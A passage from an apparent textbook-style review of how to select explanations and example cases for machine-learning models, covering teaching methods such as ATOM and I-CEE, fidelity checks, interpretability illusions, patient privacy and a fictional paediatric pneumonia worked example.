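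*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) also tested the method, with seven radiology residents and a medical student, who looked at chest X-rays and predicted whether a network would diagnose a collapsed lung. Each X-ray came with four training examples: one collapsed lung the network had diagnosed correctly, one X-ray it had correctly cleared, one false positive and one false negative. The program ran the learner model on 10,000 such sets and picked from those that led the model to predict the network's answer with near certainty.

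On average, participants predicted 6 of the network's 8 answers correctly, although the network was wrong on half of the X-rays. But no group made the predictions without an explanation. Before answering, participants also saw a map of where the network predicted the lung had collapsed. The network bases its diagnosis on how many points on this map have a high probability, so the map revealed much of the answer, and the examples may have added little.

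The learner model was also an odd stand-in for a radiologist. It started from the network's own map of each X-ray and learned only four numbers, which set how bright and how large a patch had to be to count as a collapsed lung. A radiologist has to learn from the X-ray itself, and already has opinions, formed over years, about what a collapsed lung looks like.

### More realistic learner models

A learner model is useful only if it reacts to explanations as people do. The later paper *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) reports that the predictions of the learner model used in the photograph experiments correlated only weakly with people's answers. It replaces that model with one based on psychology.

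In their theory, a person looks at a saliency map and compares it with the map she would have drawn herself to justify each possible label. If the highlighted area looks like her own reason for "quill" and not like her reason for "toaster", she becomes more confident that the model chose "quill". The learner model multiplies her initial belief in each label by

λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Similarity compares the model's map with the person's own, and λ, the only adjustable number, sets how quickly the weight falls as the maps become less alike.

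To get the initial beliefs, the researchers asked one group to guess the model's labels without seeing maps. Other people outlined the parts of each photograph they considered important for each label. The learner model's predictions for 89 photographs then had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the answers of people who saw the maps.

This is a big improvement, but the method needs guesses and outlines for every photograph, so it can't predict reactions to a new photograph until more are collected. It also predicts the average person's reactions. A hospital could build one learner model from radiologists' outlines and another from parents', so that the difference between the two comes from data rather than a guess about what each group knows. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* recommends separate learner models for groups such as engineers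 and clinicians. It also recommends testing each one on explanations that should mislead people as well as ones that should help, because a learner model that always predicts success would otherwise look accurate.

Using an existing AI model as the stand-in is quicker. *WeNLEX* (2026) describes a system that explains chest X-ray classifications in sentences. To test the sentences, its developers give them to CheXagent, a model that handles both images and text, and ask it whether a particular finding is present, both with and without the X-ray. They then compare its answers with the classifier's. This is much cheaper than recruiting radiologists, but a text that named the finding would pass regardless of the reasons it gave. Passing also would not show that a parent could understand the text.

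### Working out what someone believes from wrong guesses

In the block example, the designer knew each audience's starting beliefs. Zhu also assumes this, calls the assumption strong, and suggests that a teacher could test the learner instead. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) introduces ATOM, a method that does this by asking the learner a question before each example.

Their main illustration is a student learning fractions. If she says that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5, she is probably treating multiplication like addition, by keeping the common denominator and multiplying only the numerators. If another student says that 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6, he is treating addition like multiplication. The first student needs more multiplication examples, especially ones with equal denominators, and the second needs more addition examples.

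ATOM starts with a list of student types, each with its own starting beliefs. It then repeats four steps:

1. It asks a question and records the student's guess.
2. It shows the correct answer.
3. It works out how likely each type would have been to make all the guesses so far, given the examples already shown, and picks the likeliest type.
4. It assumes that the student is of this type and chooses the next example to raise her belief in the correct rule as much as possible.

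A designer could do the same with the blocks by asking a reader to guess where the model put the large red ball before showing the answer. Someone in audience 1 would go by colour and answer A with probability 0.6, while someone in audience 2 would answer A with probability 0.2. If the reader answers A, ATOM treats them as a member of audience 1. When the two audiences are equally common, this inference is wrong a quarter of the time, so it helps to ask more than one question.

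Ross and Andreas first taught simulated students fractions, English past tenses and a number puzzle. ATOM did almost as well as a teacher who knew each student's type from the start. In the number puzzle, a student might believe that a rule applies to numbers greater than 4 when it really applies to numbers greater than 2. Only 3 and 4 can show her the mistake, and ATOM picked such numbers about as early as the fully informed teacher did. GPT-4, which they used for comparison, taught the simulated students less efficiently.

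People then had ten minutes to work out what a "mystery machine" did to numbers. Each person received two hints, one of them false, so that everyone had a known misconception. ATOM identified which kind of false hint a person had received 71.33% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 52.61% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet people learned about equally well from ATOM and GPT-4. Both did significantly better than a teacher that picked examples at random, but only for people whose false hint was about which numbers the machine accepted.

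So a better diagnosis of the student didn't lead to better teaching. This may be because GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers, which are easier for people to work with, while ATOM chose examples only by how many wrong rules they eliminated. The human experiment also had no group that saw well-chosen examples in a fixed order, so we can't tell whether people benefited from ATOM adapting to them or just from seeing better examples than random ones.

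ATOM would also be harder to use on a diagnosis model. Someone would have to list the possible misconceptions in advance, and a doctor's beliefs about how a neural network analyzes an X-ray are unlikely to fit a short list.

### How I-CEE chooses images

*I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) estimates a person's expertise from how she labels images, so it doesn't need such a list. It then picks training images to help her predict what an image-recognition model will do.

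The method first searches the model for a fixed number of concepts, which are patterns in the network's intermediate numbers. A concept may or may not match something a person could name, such as a bird's beak. The method looks for concepts such that the model's answers can be recovered from how strongly each one appears in an image. Rong and colleagues used 8 concepts for simple shapes and 64 for photographs.

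Next, the person labels some images. The program gives each concept a weight from 0 to 1, multiplies the concept's scores by it, and passes the result through the rest of the network. It adjusts only the weights, until the output matches her labels as closely as possible. These weights form her expertise vector. If every weight is 1, the simulated user classifies images as the model does. The simulated user can't tell two species apart if the concepts that distinguish them have weights near 0.

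The vector resembles relevance weights based on use, but I-CEE uses it to choose examples that fill gaps in a person's knowledge rather than examples of the features she already relies on. This should work better when the model relies on a feature she would overlook.

Finally, the program scores every training image:

score = g(y | image) − g(y | image, map)

Here y is the model's label and g is the simulated user's probability for that label. In the second term, the saliency map covers up the parts of the image that mattered little to the model. A positive score means that seeing the parts that mattered most to the model makes the simulated user less confident in its label. The program shows the images with the highest scores, along with their maps and the model's labels.

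It may seem strange to prefer examples that make the model's answer less convincing. Bayesian Teaching does the opposite and picks examples that raise the learner's belief in that answer. Rong and colleagues base their choice on the hypercorrection effect, a finding in psychology that people learn more from a correction when they were confident in their mistake. But the score doesn't quite measure this, as three invented images show:

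| Image | Belief in the model's label without map | With map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

The simulated user disagrees strongly with the model about image 2, so the hypercorrection effect would be a reason to show it. But the score ranks image 1 higher, where she agreed with the model throughout and only became less sure. The program also scores each image separately, so it could pick twenty that all illustrate the same point.

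### Does I-CEE work?

Rong and colleagues first tested whether examples need to match the user's expertise. They made pictures of red and orange cylinders and cubes, which a model sorted into four classes. One simulated user noticed only colour and the other only shape. They retrained the colour user on examples chosen for it (a matched selection) and, separately, on examples chosen for the shape user (a mismatched one). The colour user predicted the model's answers well after the matched examples and poorly after the mismatched ones. When Bayesian Teaching chose the examples, it made little difference which user they were chosen for.

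This is the most direct evidence that fitting examples to an audience matters, but the test was very favourable. The two users had opposite blind spots, and the simulation used to choose the examples was also used as the student. The result may not apply to real people if they learn differently from the simulation.

I-CEE had mixed results in simulations on real photographs. On small everyday images, it did better than Bayesian Teaching but worse than two standard methods for choosing training data. On images of birds and German traffic signs, it was the best method at most sample sizes.

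The human study had 100 participants, half of whom saw images chosen by I-CEE and half by Bayesian Teaching. Everyone completed the task for both birds and traffic signs. They first studied images from four classes combined into two, and wrote down how to tell the two apart. They then saw 20 training images with saliency maps and the model's labels, and predicted which of the four classes the model would choose for 15 new images.

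The I-CEE group's accuracy was higher by 11.5% on traffic signs (p = 0.007), but the two groups did not differ significantly overall on birds. On the six test birds that the model got wrong, the I-CEE group scored 46.3% and the other group 40.3%, but Rong and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. If the overall scores were about equal, the I-CEE group must have done slightly worse on the birds that the model got right.

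The traffic-sign result may reflect how well participants learned the signs more than how well they understood the model. The model classified 99% of signs correctly, so anyone who learned to tell the four classes apart could predict its answers almost perfectly. Rong and colleagues also explain that the Bayesian Teaching images showed the important features of only two of the classes. Showing five images of each class might have worked as well as I-CEE, but no group in the study saw such a selection.

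For birds, an inaccurate simulation may have been part of the problem. The simulated user's answers matched the labels it was supposed to imitate only about 63% of the time, compared with 100% for traffic signs, so the examples chosen for it may not have suited any particular person.

The study's main limitation is that it didn't measure participants' own expertise. The opening exercise taught all of them to think like one preset simulated user, who confused certain classes, and I-CEE chose its images for that user. No participant saw images chosen for a different kind of user, so the study compared matched and mismatched images only in simulation. It therefore supports choosing examples to correct a known misconception, which is useful when most readers share one, but it doesn't show that people learn more from examples chosen for them individually.

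Choosing examples for individuals would also mean asking each person to label images first. A paediatrician might be willing to label ten X-rays to get better explanations from a program, but probably not several hundred. Rong and colleagues leave open how to estimate expertise from a small number of labels.

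## Checking that the selection does not misstate the model

People accept an explanation more easily when it matches what they already believe, but a model may reach its answer in a way nobody in the audience would expect. Schneider and Handali warn that an explanation can become less faithful to the model as it moves closer to the reader's prior beliefs. For example, a paediatrician who diagnoses pneumonia by counting breaths will probably like an explanation about breathing rate, but it will mislead her about the model if the model relied on a blood marker instead.

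Fidelity and interpretability don't always conflict. As Schneider and Handali point out, several explanations of the same prediction can be about equally faithful, so the designer can pick the one the reader finds most natural while losing little fidelity. They suggest measuring both with and without personalisation to see how much of one the designer is giving up for the other. They also want everyone to get explanations of the same quality, so it is worth comparing the explanations across audiences. If the doctors' version is faithful and the parents' version isn't, the parents are less likely to notice the problem than doctors would be.

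### Coverage and the largest contributor

The easiest check is coverage, the share of the total absolute attribution that the shown features carry. No single threshold suits every model, so the designer should compare the list's coverage with the highest coverage possible for a list of the same length. For the loan applicant, fitting the list to the audience lowered coverage by 11 percentage points. If even the best three features cover only 30%, coverage is low because the model relies on many features, not because the list was fitted to the audience, and any short list will make the model look simpler than it is.

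A list can have good coverage and still omit the feature that mattered most. If the shown features carry 70% of the total and one missing feature carries 25%, the list would meet most coverage minimums. The designer should also check that the list includes the largest contributor.

It also helps to check that the list includes the largest contributor in each direction, because a list with high coverage can still omit one. For example, every feature on a list might have raised the probability of pneumonia, while the list leaves out the normal oxygen level that lowered it most.

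Neither check can catch an error in the attributions themselves. For that, the designer has to go back to the model.

### Testing the shown features on their own

Schneider and Handali's test for the bird image was whether the model would reach the same decision if it relied mainly on the head. A hospital can run a similar test on a patient's record by keeping the shown features at the patient's own values, replacing all the others with values from other patients, and running the model a few hundred times. If the diagnosis changes in most of the runs, the shown features can't account for the original diagnosis.

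A selection that fails this test usually misstates the model, but one that passes can still do so. A model that calls nearly every patient healthy will keep doing so whichever features are kept, so the designer should also run the test with no features kept. The designer should compare probabilities as well as diagnoses. If the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the diagnosis is unchanged, but the shown features explain much less of the prediction than if the probability had stayed at 0.95.

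Replacing values can also create impossible patients, such as a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms. The model was never trained on anyone like that, so its output may reveal little about how it treats real children. The designer can avoid this by taking replacement values only from similar patients. But similar patients also have similar values for the hidden features, so the replacements may restore information from the feature that the list left out.

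Correlated features cause the most serious problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model's output in every case and still name the wrong feature. In their proof, the data contain two features, x₁ and x₂, which always have the same value. The model uses only x₂:

model: predict 1 if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: predict 1 if x₁ ≥ 0

The two rules agree on every case in the data, so fidelity is perfect by the usual measure, even though the model never uses x₁. Real features are rarely identical, but Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a misleading explanation can exist whenever a simple model can reconstruct the features left out from those the explanation is allowed to include. For example, a postcode may reveal a good deal about race.

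To expose the wrong rule, someone has to change x₁ while holding x₂ fixed and see that the model's output doesn't change. This again requires inventing cases that never occur. It seems best to run the test twice, once with realistic replacements and once with the correlated features separated. If the results differ, the designer should suspect that the model is using a feature left out of the explanation instead of one that is shown.

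### Trust won by hiding features

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used data on about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and shouldn't use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail stays and failures to appear in court.

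The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to people directly. They also fitted three other sets of rules that imitated its predictions. 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the imitations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

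| Rules shown | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the wanted features of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten people in each group, one or two students could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The difference between students who saw race and gender and those who didn't is much too large to explain that way, and the students' written reasons were also mostly about those two features. All of the imitations agreed with the model on at least 97% of cases, so a designer who checked only agreement would have approved them all.

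Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, which most designers don't. But a bank could produce much the same result by accident if it surveyed applicants and left out the features they considered unfair. The experiment is good evidence that selection can lead people to trust a model more than they should. It is weaker evidence of what judges would do with real defendants, since law students answered a single question about a hypothetical deployment.

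In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but letting readers ask about features the explanation leaves out seems a sensible precaution.

### Comparing the examples with their neighbours

The choice of past patients can also mislead. If a hospital shows a parent three earlier children and all three had pneumonia, she will probably conclude that children like hers nearly always have it. The designer can check this by finding the 50 most similar past patients, for example, and counting how many had the disease. If only 28 did, the three cases overstate the rate. Showing two with pneumonia and one without would be closer, but three cases can't convey a rate precisely, so it is better to state next to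 them that 28 of the 50 had it.

The check involves two counts across the 50 similar patients. The recorded diagnoses show how many had pneumonia, and the model's predictions show how many it classifies as having it. If the model predicts pneumonia for 45 and only 28 had it, the doctor needs to know about that difference more than she needs to see any individual case.

Filtering examples for the audience also changes the neighbourhood. The 50 most similar children may have a different rate of disease from the 50 most similar patients of any age, so the designer should calculate the rate for both groups. A neighbourhood also has no natural size, and a rate that changes sharply between 30 and 100 patients is a poor basis for any claim about "patients like this one". Cases near the decision boundary and contrast cases will often fail this check because the program picks them for their position,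 not because they are representative. That is acceptable if the label makes their purpose clear.

### When the collection decides the pattern

The collection the examples come from can also determine what they seem to show. The clearest demonstration involves BERT, a language model from Google that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers. Researchers call each position in this list a neuron. To work out what a neuron responds to, they often look at the sentences that give it the highest values.

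Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in several collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear idea of what the neuron meant, which the next collection would have contradicted.

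Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. The researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, which held 624,712 sentences in total. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked for a neuron or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets but only 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

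The researchers also ranked sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that, in this setting, a convincing description doesn't distinguish a real part of the model from a random direction. It also notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. With 25 neurons and 33 directions, the figures are rough, but the gap between 80% and 14% is not in doubt.

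Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since one annotator found about three times as many per set as another. But the sentences mostly did have something in common. Sentences from one collection lie close together in BERT's representation, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction will often be alike. Some neurons tracked the same words in all four collections, so top examples have some value. But Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test any interpretation on more than one dataset.

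Suppose a hospital shows a doctor the three children with the highest predicted risk, and all three caught the same virus in the same winter. She may think the model has learned to recognise the virus, when the children share it only because the records came from that winter. The hospital can check by drawing the examples again from another year or another clinic. It can also mix in sets of three random patients to find out how readily its doctors see patterns in those.

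### Sampling more widely

Researchers who study the inside of language models now often look beyond the top examples. Many use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. There can be millions of units, so a language model writes their descriptions from sample texts.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the 40 short texts that a language model uses to describe each unit. Descriptions based only on the texts that activated the unit most strongly were concise and accurate for those texts, but missed much of what else activated it. Random sampling from a broader set produced descriptions that covered more but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Sampling evenly from ten levels of activation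 could make the descriptions too broad to mean anything.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows what the strongest examples can leave out. For one unit of an image model, the strongest examples all contain a tennis ball. At lower activation levels, the images mostly show green surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would call it a tennis-ball unit and not learn that it also responds to the court.

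Showing a mixture of the strongest and more ordinary examples seems a reasonable compromise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes descriptions from up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, then tests them on separate articles. Some of the tests use texts that activate a similar unit but not the one in question, which helps catch descriptions that are too vague. For a diagnosis model, the equivalent would be to show a doctor a few ordinary patients as well as the most striking ones, then ask her about patients she hasn't seen.

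Wider sampling, however, leaves more to chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores for such descriptions depend on choices that should not matter. For one common score on a small language model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. On three of the four scores studied, the ten best units from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a minimum list of details to report. A hospital that samples its examples at random could do a simple version of the check by drawing them several times and seeing whether a doctor reaches the same conclusion each time.

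### What readers infer from what is missing

Even a selection that passes all of these checks can mislead people who don't know how the designer made it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested what people conclude from information that an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them predictions of the risk of chronic diseases. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

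- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction would change as two measurements varied
- a counterfactual, giving changes that would alter the prediction
- the whole model, which was either a decision tree or an equation with its weights.

The models were simple enough for every explanation to be perfectly faithful, so errors couldn't come from a bad approximation. For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the answer to one statement, while the other concerned something the explanation left out, so its right answer was always "cannot infer".

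People understood moderately well what the explanations showed, answering correctly 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the whole model. They did much worse on questions about what the explanations left out. The best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, only slightly better than guessing among three answers. Across all eight questions, people chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times on average, although it was the correct answer four times.

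One mistake people tended to make was assuming that the two measurements on the map were the most important ones. The researchers had picked them at random from those the model used. A parent who sees three features will probably make the same assumption, even if the designer chose them because they are familiar.

People who drew a conclusion they couldn't support were more confident than those who recognised they couldn't tell. The difference was significant for the bar chart and the whole model but not for the other two.

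Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Their results for the map and the bar chart fit this conclusion, but they compared only four kinds of explanation, and each had its own statements, which may not have been equally difficult. The pattern also doesn't hold for individuals, since people who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better or worse at recognising what was missing.

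### Disclosing the selection rule

The last check is whether readers can find out how the designer chose what they see. Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclosing an explanation's limits is enough, because an explanation leaves out too many things and readers may not know how to apply the warning. They suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as the map and the bar chart, though they did not test this. The bail experiment also casts doubt on disclosure. Lakkaraju and Bastani told participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender trusted the model anyway.

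A general warning is therefore unlikely to help much, but a specific one might. For features, the note could read: "We chose these three because most parents know them. The model relied most on a blood test for inflammation, which is not listed." A designer who has to write that will probably realise that listing the blood test is simpler. For past patients, the note should say which collection was searched, how it was filtered and how the patients were ranked, for example "the three most similar children treated here since 2020; we did not consider adults".

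### "Every explanation selects"

All explanations leave things out, so a designer would be largely right to say that it is unfair to object to one that does so for the reader's benefit. Miller's review found that people's own explanations are selective too, and showing everything doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people who saw the entire model answered only half of the questions about its visible contents correctly, and they found it harder to understand than the map or the bar chart.

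This reply justifies keeping explanations short by leaving out features with tiny attributions, choosing the more familiar of two features that mattered about equally, or showing a doctor three similar patients instead of three thousand. In each case, a reader who later saw the full list would learn some detail but have little reason to change her mind about the model.

The need to select features for an audience doesn't justify leaving one out because the reader would object to it. The law students who saw race and gender reached nearly the opposite conclusion from those who didn't, so omitting those features changed the answer to the question they were asking. The need to select also doesn't justify including features the model never used, as the imitation that 88% of students trusted did, because adding a false reason isn't selection.

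Someone who has seen all the candidate features and training examples can check the selection by asking whether the reader would decide differently if she saw them too. It helps if the checker doesn't benefit from the reader's agreement. The answer also depends on what the reader is using the explanation for.

### The privacy of patients shown as examples

A feature list describes only the current patient, but a training example shows part of another patient's medical record. Removing the name often isn't enough to hide who that patient is. A parent who reads about a four-year-old girl with a rare blood disorder, admitted last March, may well know the family. Calling her a training example also reveals that the hospital treated her and used her record.

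The risk is lower for prototypes, which many other patients resemble, than for criticisms and influential examples, which are often unusual enough to be easy to recognise. Someone who can request explanations for invented patients could use them to collect real records one at a time, so the hospital should limit and log such requests.

The simplest protection is to show real cases only to staff who are already allowed to see those records. This leaves the examples unaltered, but parents see none of them. Asking past patients for consent is fairer to them, but it leaves fewer cases to choose from, and the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

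Another option is to make the records less precise. Under a rule called k-anonymity, each record must share its potentially identifying details, such as age, sex and district, with at least k − 1 others. The hospital might replace "7 months" with "under 2 years" and delete the record of any patient who still stands out. But a few months of age can matter a great deal when a baby has a chest infection, and the deleted records will often be the rare cases a doctor most needed to see.

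A hospital could also show an invented patient who combines several real ones. This protects individuals better if the composite draws on enough people, but the composite is not a training example and may describe a child who couldn't exist.

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee. It adds random noise so that the output would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. This can work for a count, such as how many similar children had pneumonia, although the noise badly distorts small counts. A real record can't be displayed this way. Differential privacy is also almost the opposite of looking for influential examples, which matter because removing one person would change the result.

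However a hospital alters a record, it should run the altered version through the model again. If the model predicted pneumonia from the child's real record but not from the altered one, the example no longer supports the claim on its label. For doctors, the best choice is probably real records with names and dates removed, shown in the system where they already read patients' notes. Parents could get a count of similar children and, if they want to picture one, a composite patient clearly labeled as invented.

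## A worked diagnosis for a paediatrician and a parent

The patients and records in this example are fictional. A six-year-old boy has pneumonia, and a hospital's model estimates the probability that bacteria rather than a virus caused it. The model gives 72% for this boy, compared with a baseline of 20%. The cause matters because antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses. His paediatrician and his mother both want to know why the estimate is so high.

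Symptoms, blood tests and X-rays cannot reliably distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia in children, according to *Childhood community-acquired pneumonia* (Meyer Sauteur, 2023). So a paediatrician should be somewhat suspicious of a confident prediction, and a good explanation would help her check whether that suspicion is justified.

### Three features for each reader

The table shows the boy's attributions in percentage points, along with relevance weights from an imaginary survey of parents. C-reactive protein is a blood marker of inflammation, and crackles are sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope.

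| Feature | This boy | Attribution | Parents' weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein | 64 mg/L | +20 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Fast breathing | 36 breaths a minute | +12 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Low oxygen | 92% saturation | +10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Fever duration | 5 days | +8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Crackles | on one side | +6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Age | 6 years | −4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The attributions add up to 52, which is the difference between 20% and 72%. Ignoring their signs, they add up to 60.

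The paediatrician understands all six features, so the designer can ignore the weights and show her the three largest attributions: C-reactive protein, fast breathing and low oxygen. Their coverage is 42/60, or 70%, the most any three features can reach.

She may well wonder why fast breathing and low oxygen together added 22 points to the boy's prediction. Meyer Sauteur calls fast breathing the most important clinical sign of pneumonia, because it goes with low oxygen, changes on the X-ray and more severe illness. That makes it a good sign of how ill a child is, but not obviously a sign of bacteria. Fever can also raise a child's breathing rate by about 10 breaths a minute for each degree, so some of the 12 points for breathing may be due to his temperature.

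For the mother, ranking by score selects fast breathing, fever duration and low oxygen. Coverage falls to 50% (30/60), and the list drops C-reactive protein, the largest contributor. She would probably conclude that the model relied mostly on things she noticed at home, even though a blood test mattered more than any of them.

The designer can fix this by requiring the list to include the largest contributor and calling it "a blood test for inflammation". The list becomes the blood test, fast breathing and fever duration, with a coverage of 40/60, or 67%, only three percentage points below the paediatrician's list. The new label alone might have been enough, since the blood test needs a weight of only just over 0.25 to score higher than low oxygen. But nobody has surveyed parents about the new label, so it is safer to require the feature.

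Low oxygen is left off the mother's list. She should still hear about it, because it helps the doctor judge how ill her son is, but the doctor can tell her separately from the explanation of the model. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines in England, lists a saturation below 90% among the possible features of severe pneumonia in children.

Real attributions often need converting before anyone can read them this way. *Advancing risk factor identification for pediatric lobar pneumonia* explains a model's prediction for a ten-year-old, attributing +0.373 to age and +0.313 to a C-reactive protein of 53 mg/L. The model's output rose from a baseline of −1.07 to −0.195. If these numbers are log-odds, the usual unit for that type of model, the probability rose from about 26% to 45%. A doctor who read +0.313 as 31 percentage points would be badly wrong. Only the totals convert directly, so the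 designer has to recompute the attributions from the model's probabilities to get them in percentage points.

### Ten similar patients

The hospital also searches its training examples for the ten patients most similar to the boy. A smaller distance means a closer match.

| Patient | Age | Confirmed cause | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Bacterial | 0.10 |
| B | 68 | Bacterial | 0.12 |
| C | 7 | Bacterial | 0.15 |
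| D | 59 | Bacterial | 0.16 |
| E | 5 | Viral | 0.20 |
| F | 74 | Bacterial | 0.21 |
| G | 8 | Bacterial | 0.24 |
| H | 4 | Viral | 0.26 |
| I | 63 | Bacterial | 0.28 |
| J | 6 | Viral | 0.30 |

Depending on which of these patients the designer shows, the same prediction can look certain, likely or doubtful.

| Selection | Patients shown | Bacterial |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest three | A, B, C | 3 of 3 |
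| All ten | A to J | 7 of 10 |
| All five children | C, E, G, H, J | 2 of 5 |
| Children who agree with the prediction | C, G | 2 of 2 |
| Nearest three, with a penalty of 0.12 for adults | C, E, A | 2 of 3 |

The three nearest neighbours make the prediction look certain, but two of them are about 70 years old. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out that looking at the neighbours can show whether the features and the distance measure suit the task. Here, they suggest that the distance measure gives age too little weight. Even among children, the meaning of a breathing rate depends on age. By the limits Meyer Sauteur gives, 36 breaths a minute is fast for a child over five, but not for a four-year-old like patient H.

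The paediatrician would probably prefer the example patients to be children, although the evidence that doctors want to see similar patients is modest. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey of 32 clinicians, seven found similar patients clinically helpful. Another valued how accurately the method identified them, especially when they were of a similar age.

Showing only the children whose diagnosis matches the prediction is the worst choice. It guarantees that every case shown will be bacterial, whatever happened to the other children. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, because C and G are both real, similar and about the right age. A designer could do this innocently by searching for "children with the same diagnosis", and the paediatrician would have no way of knowing that three more children had a virus.

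The penalty gives a more balanced selection. It raises A's score to 0.22 and B's to 0.24, so the three lowest scores now belong to C (0.15), E (0.20) and A. Any penalty between 0.08 and 0.14 selects these same three patients. A larger one replaces A with G, which still leaves two bacterial cases out of three. Below 0.08, the selection goes back to A, B and C, all bacterial.

The count for all ten patients is the most complete, but it is easy to misread as confirming the model's 72%. Seven of the ten had bacterial pneumonia, including all five adults but only two of the five children. The paediatrician needs both the overall count and the count for children.

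### How much five children can prove

The children's cases don't prove the model wrong. Suppose that 70% of children like this boy really do have bacterial pneumonia. The probability that a random five would include two or fewer bacterial cases is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16

A result this low would happen about 16% of the time even if the model's estimate were about right.

The cases are still some evidence against a rate of 70%. Exactly two of the five would be bacterial 35% of the time if the true rate were 40%, but 13% of the time if it were 70%. All three viral cases are children, which is also a little suspicious. If age made no difference, that would happen by chance only one time in 12. But people can usually find some pattern in ten records, so the hospital should test this one on patients it hasn't looked at yet.

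The calculation also assumes that the recorded causes are right, but in real hospitals they are often uncertain. The best evidence comes from samples directly from the lungs, which doctors rarely collect from children because the procedures are invasive and require anaesthesia. They mostly rely on samples from elsewhere, such as the nose and throat. Meyer Sauteur cites a large study in which such samples contained four or more possible causes in 59% of children with pneumonia, but also in 54% of healthy children.

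Different ways of assigning the cause may partly explain why published rates vary so much. *The Etiology of Community-Acquired Pneumonia Correlates with Serum Inflammatory Markers in Children* classed 77.5% of 1,064 hospitalised children as having bacterial or possibly bacterial pneumonia. VUMC's *Community Acquired Pneumonia* (2026), an American hospital guideline, states that viruses are the most common cause in children. The patients may have differed too, but a model trained on one hospital's labels could give quite different probabilities from one trained on another's.

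With only five children, a single wrong label matters a lot. If one of the three viral cases was really bacterial, the bacterial count would be 3 of 5. At a true rate of 70%, a count of 3 or fewer would occur 47% of the time, so it would need little explanation.

### What to check next

The boy needs treatment now, so the paediatrician should start with him. She can count his breathing again for a full minute when he is quiet and his fever has come down. She can also consider findings the model doesn't use. VUMC associates viral pneumonia with a gradual onset, a mixture of nose, throat and chest symptoms, and wheezing or other abnormal sounds in both lungs. The boy has crackles on only one side, which doesn't fit that pattern.

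More tests may help, but none will settle the diagnosis. VUMC suggests testing for viruses in season if the result would affect treatment. A positive result wouldn't rule out bacteria, though. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, 27% of the children whose consensus diagnosis was bacterial pneumonia also had a virus.

In the same study, the median C-reactive protein was 58.8 mg/L in children with bacterial pneumonia and 19.4 mg/L in those with viral pneumonia, so the boy's 64 looks more like a bacterial case. But the two groups overlapped. A quarter of the bacterial group had 24.8 or less, and a quarter of the viral group had 46.7 or more.

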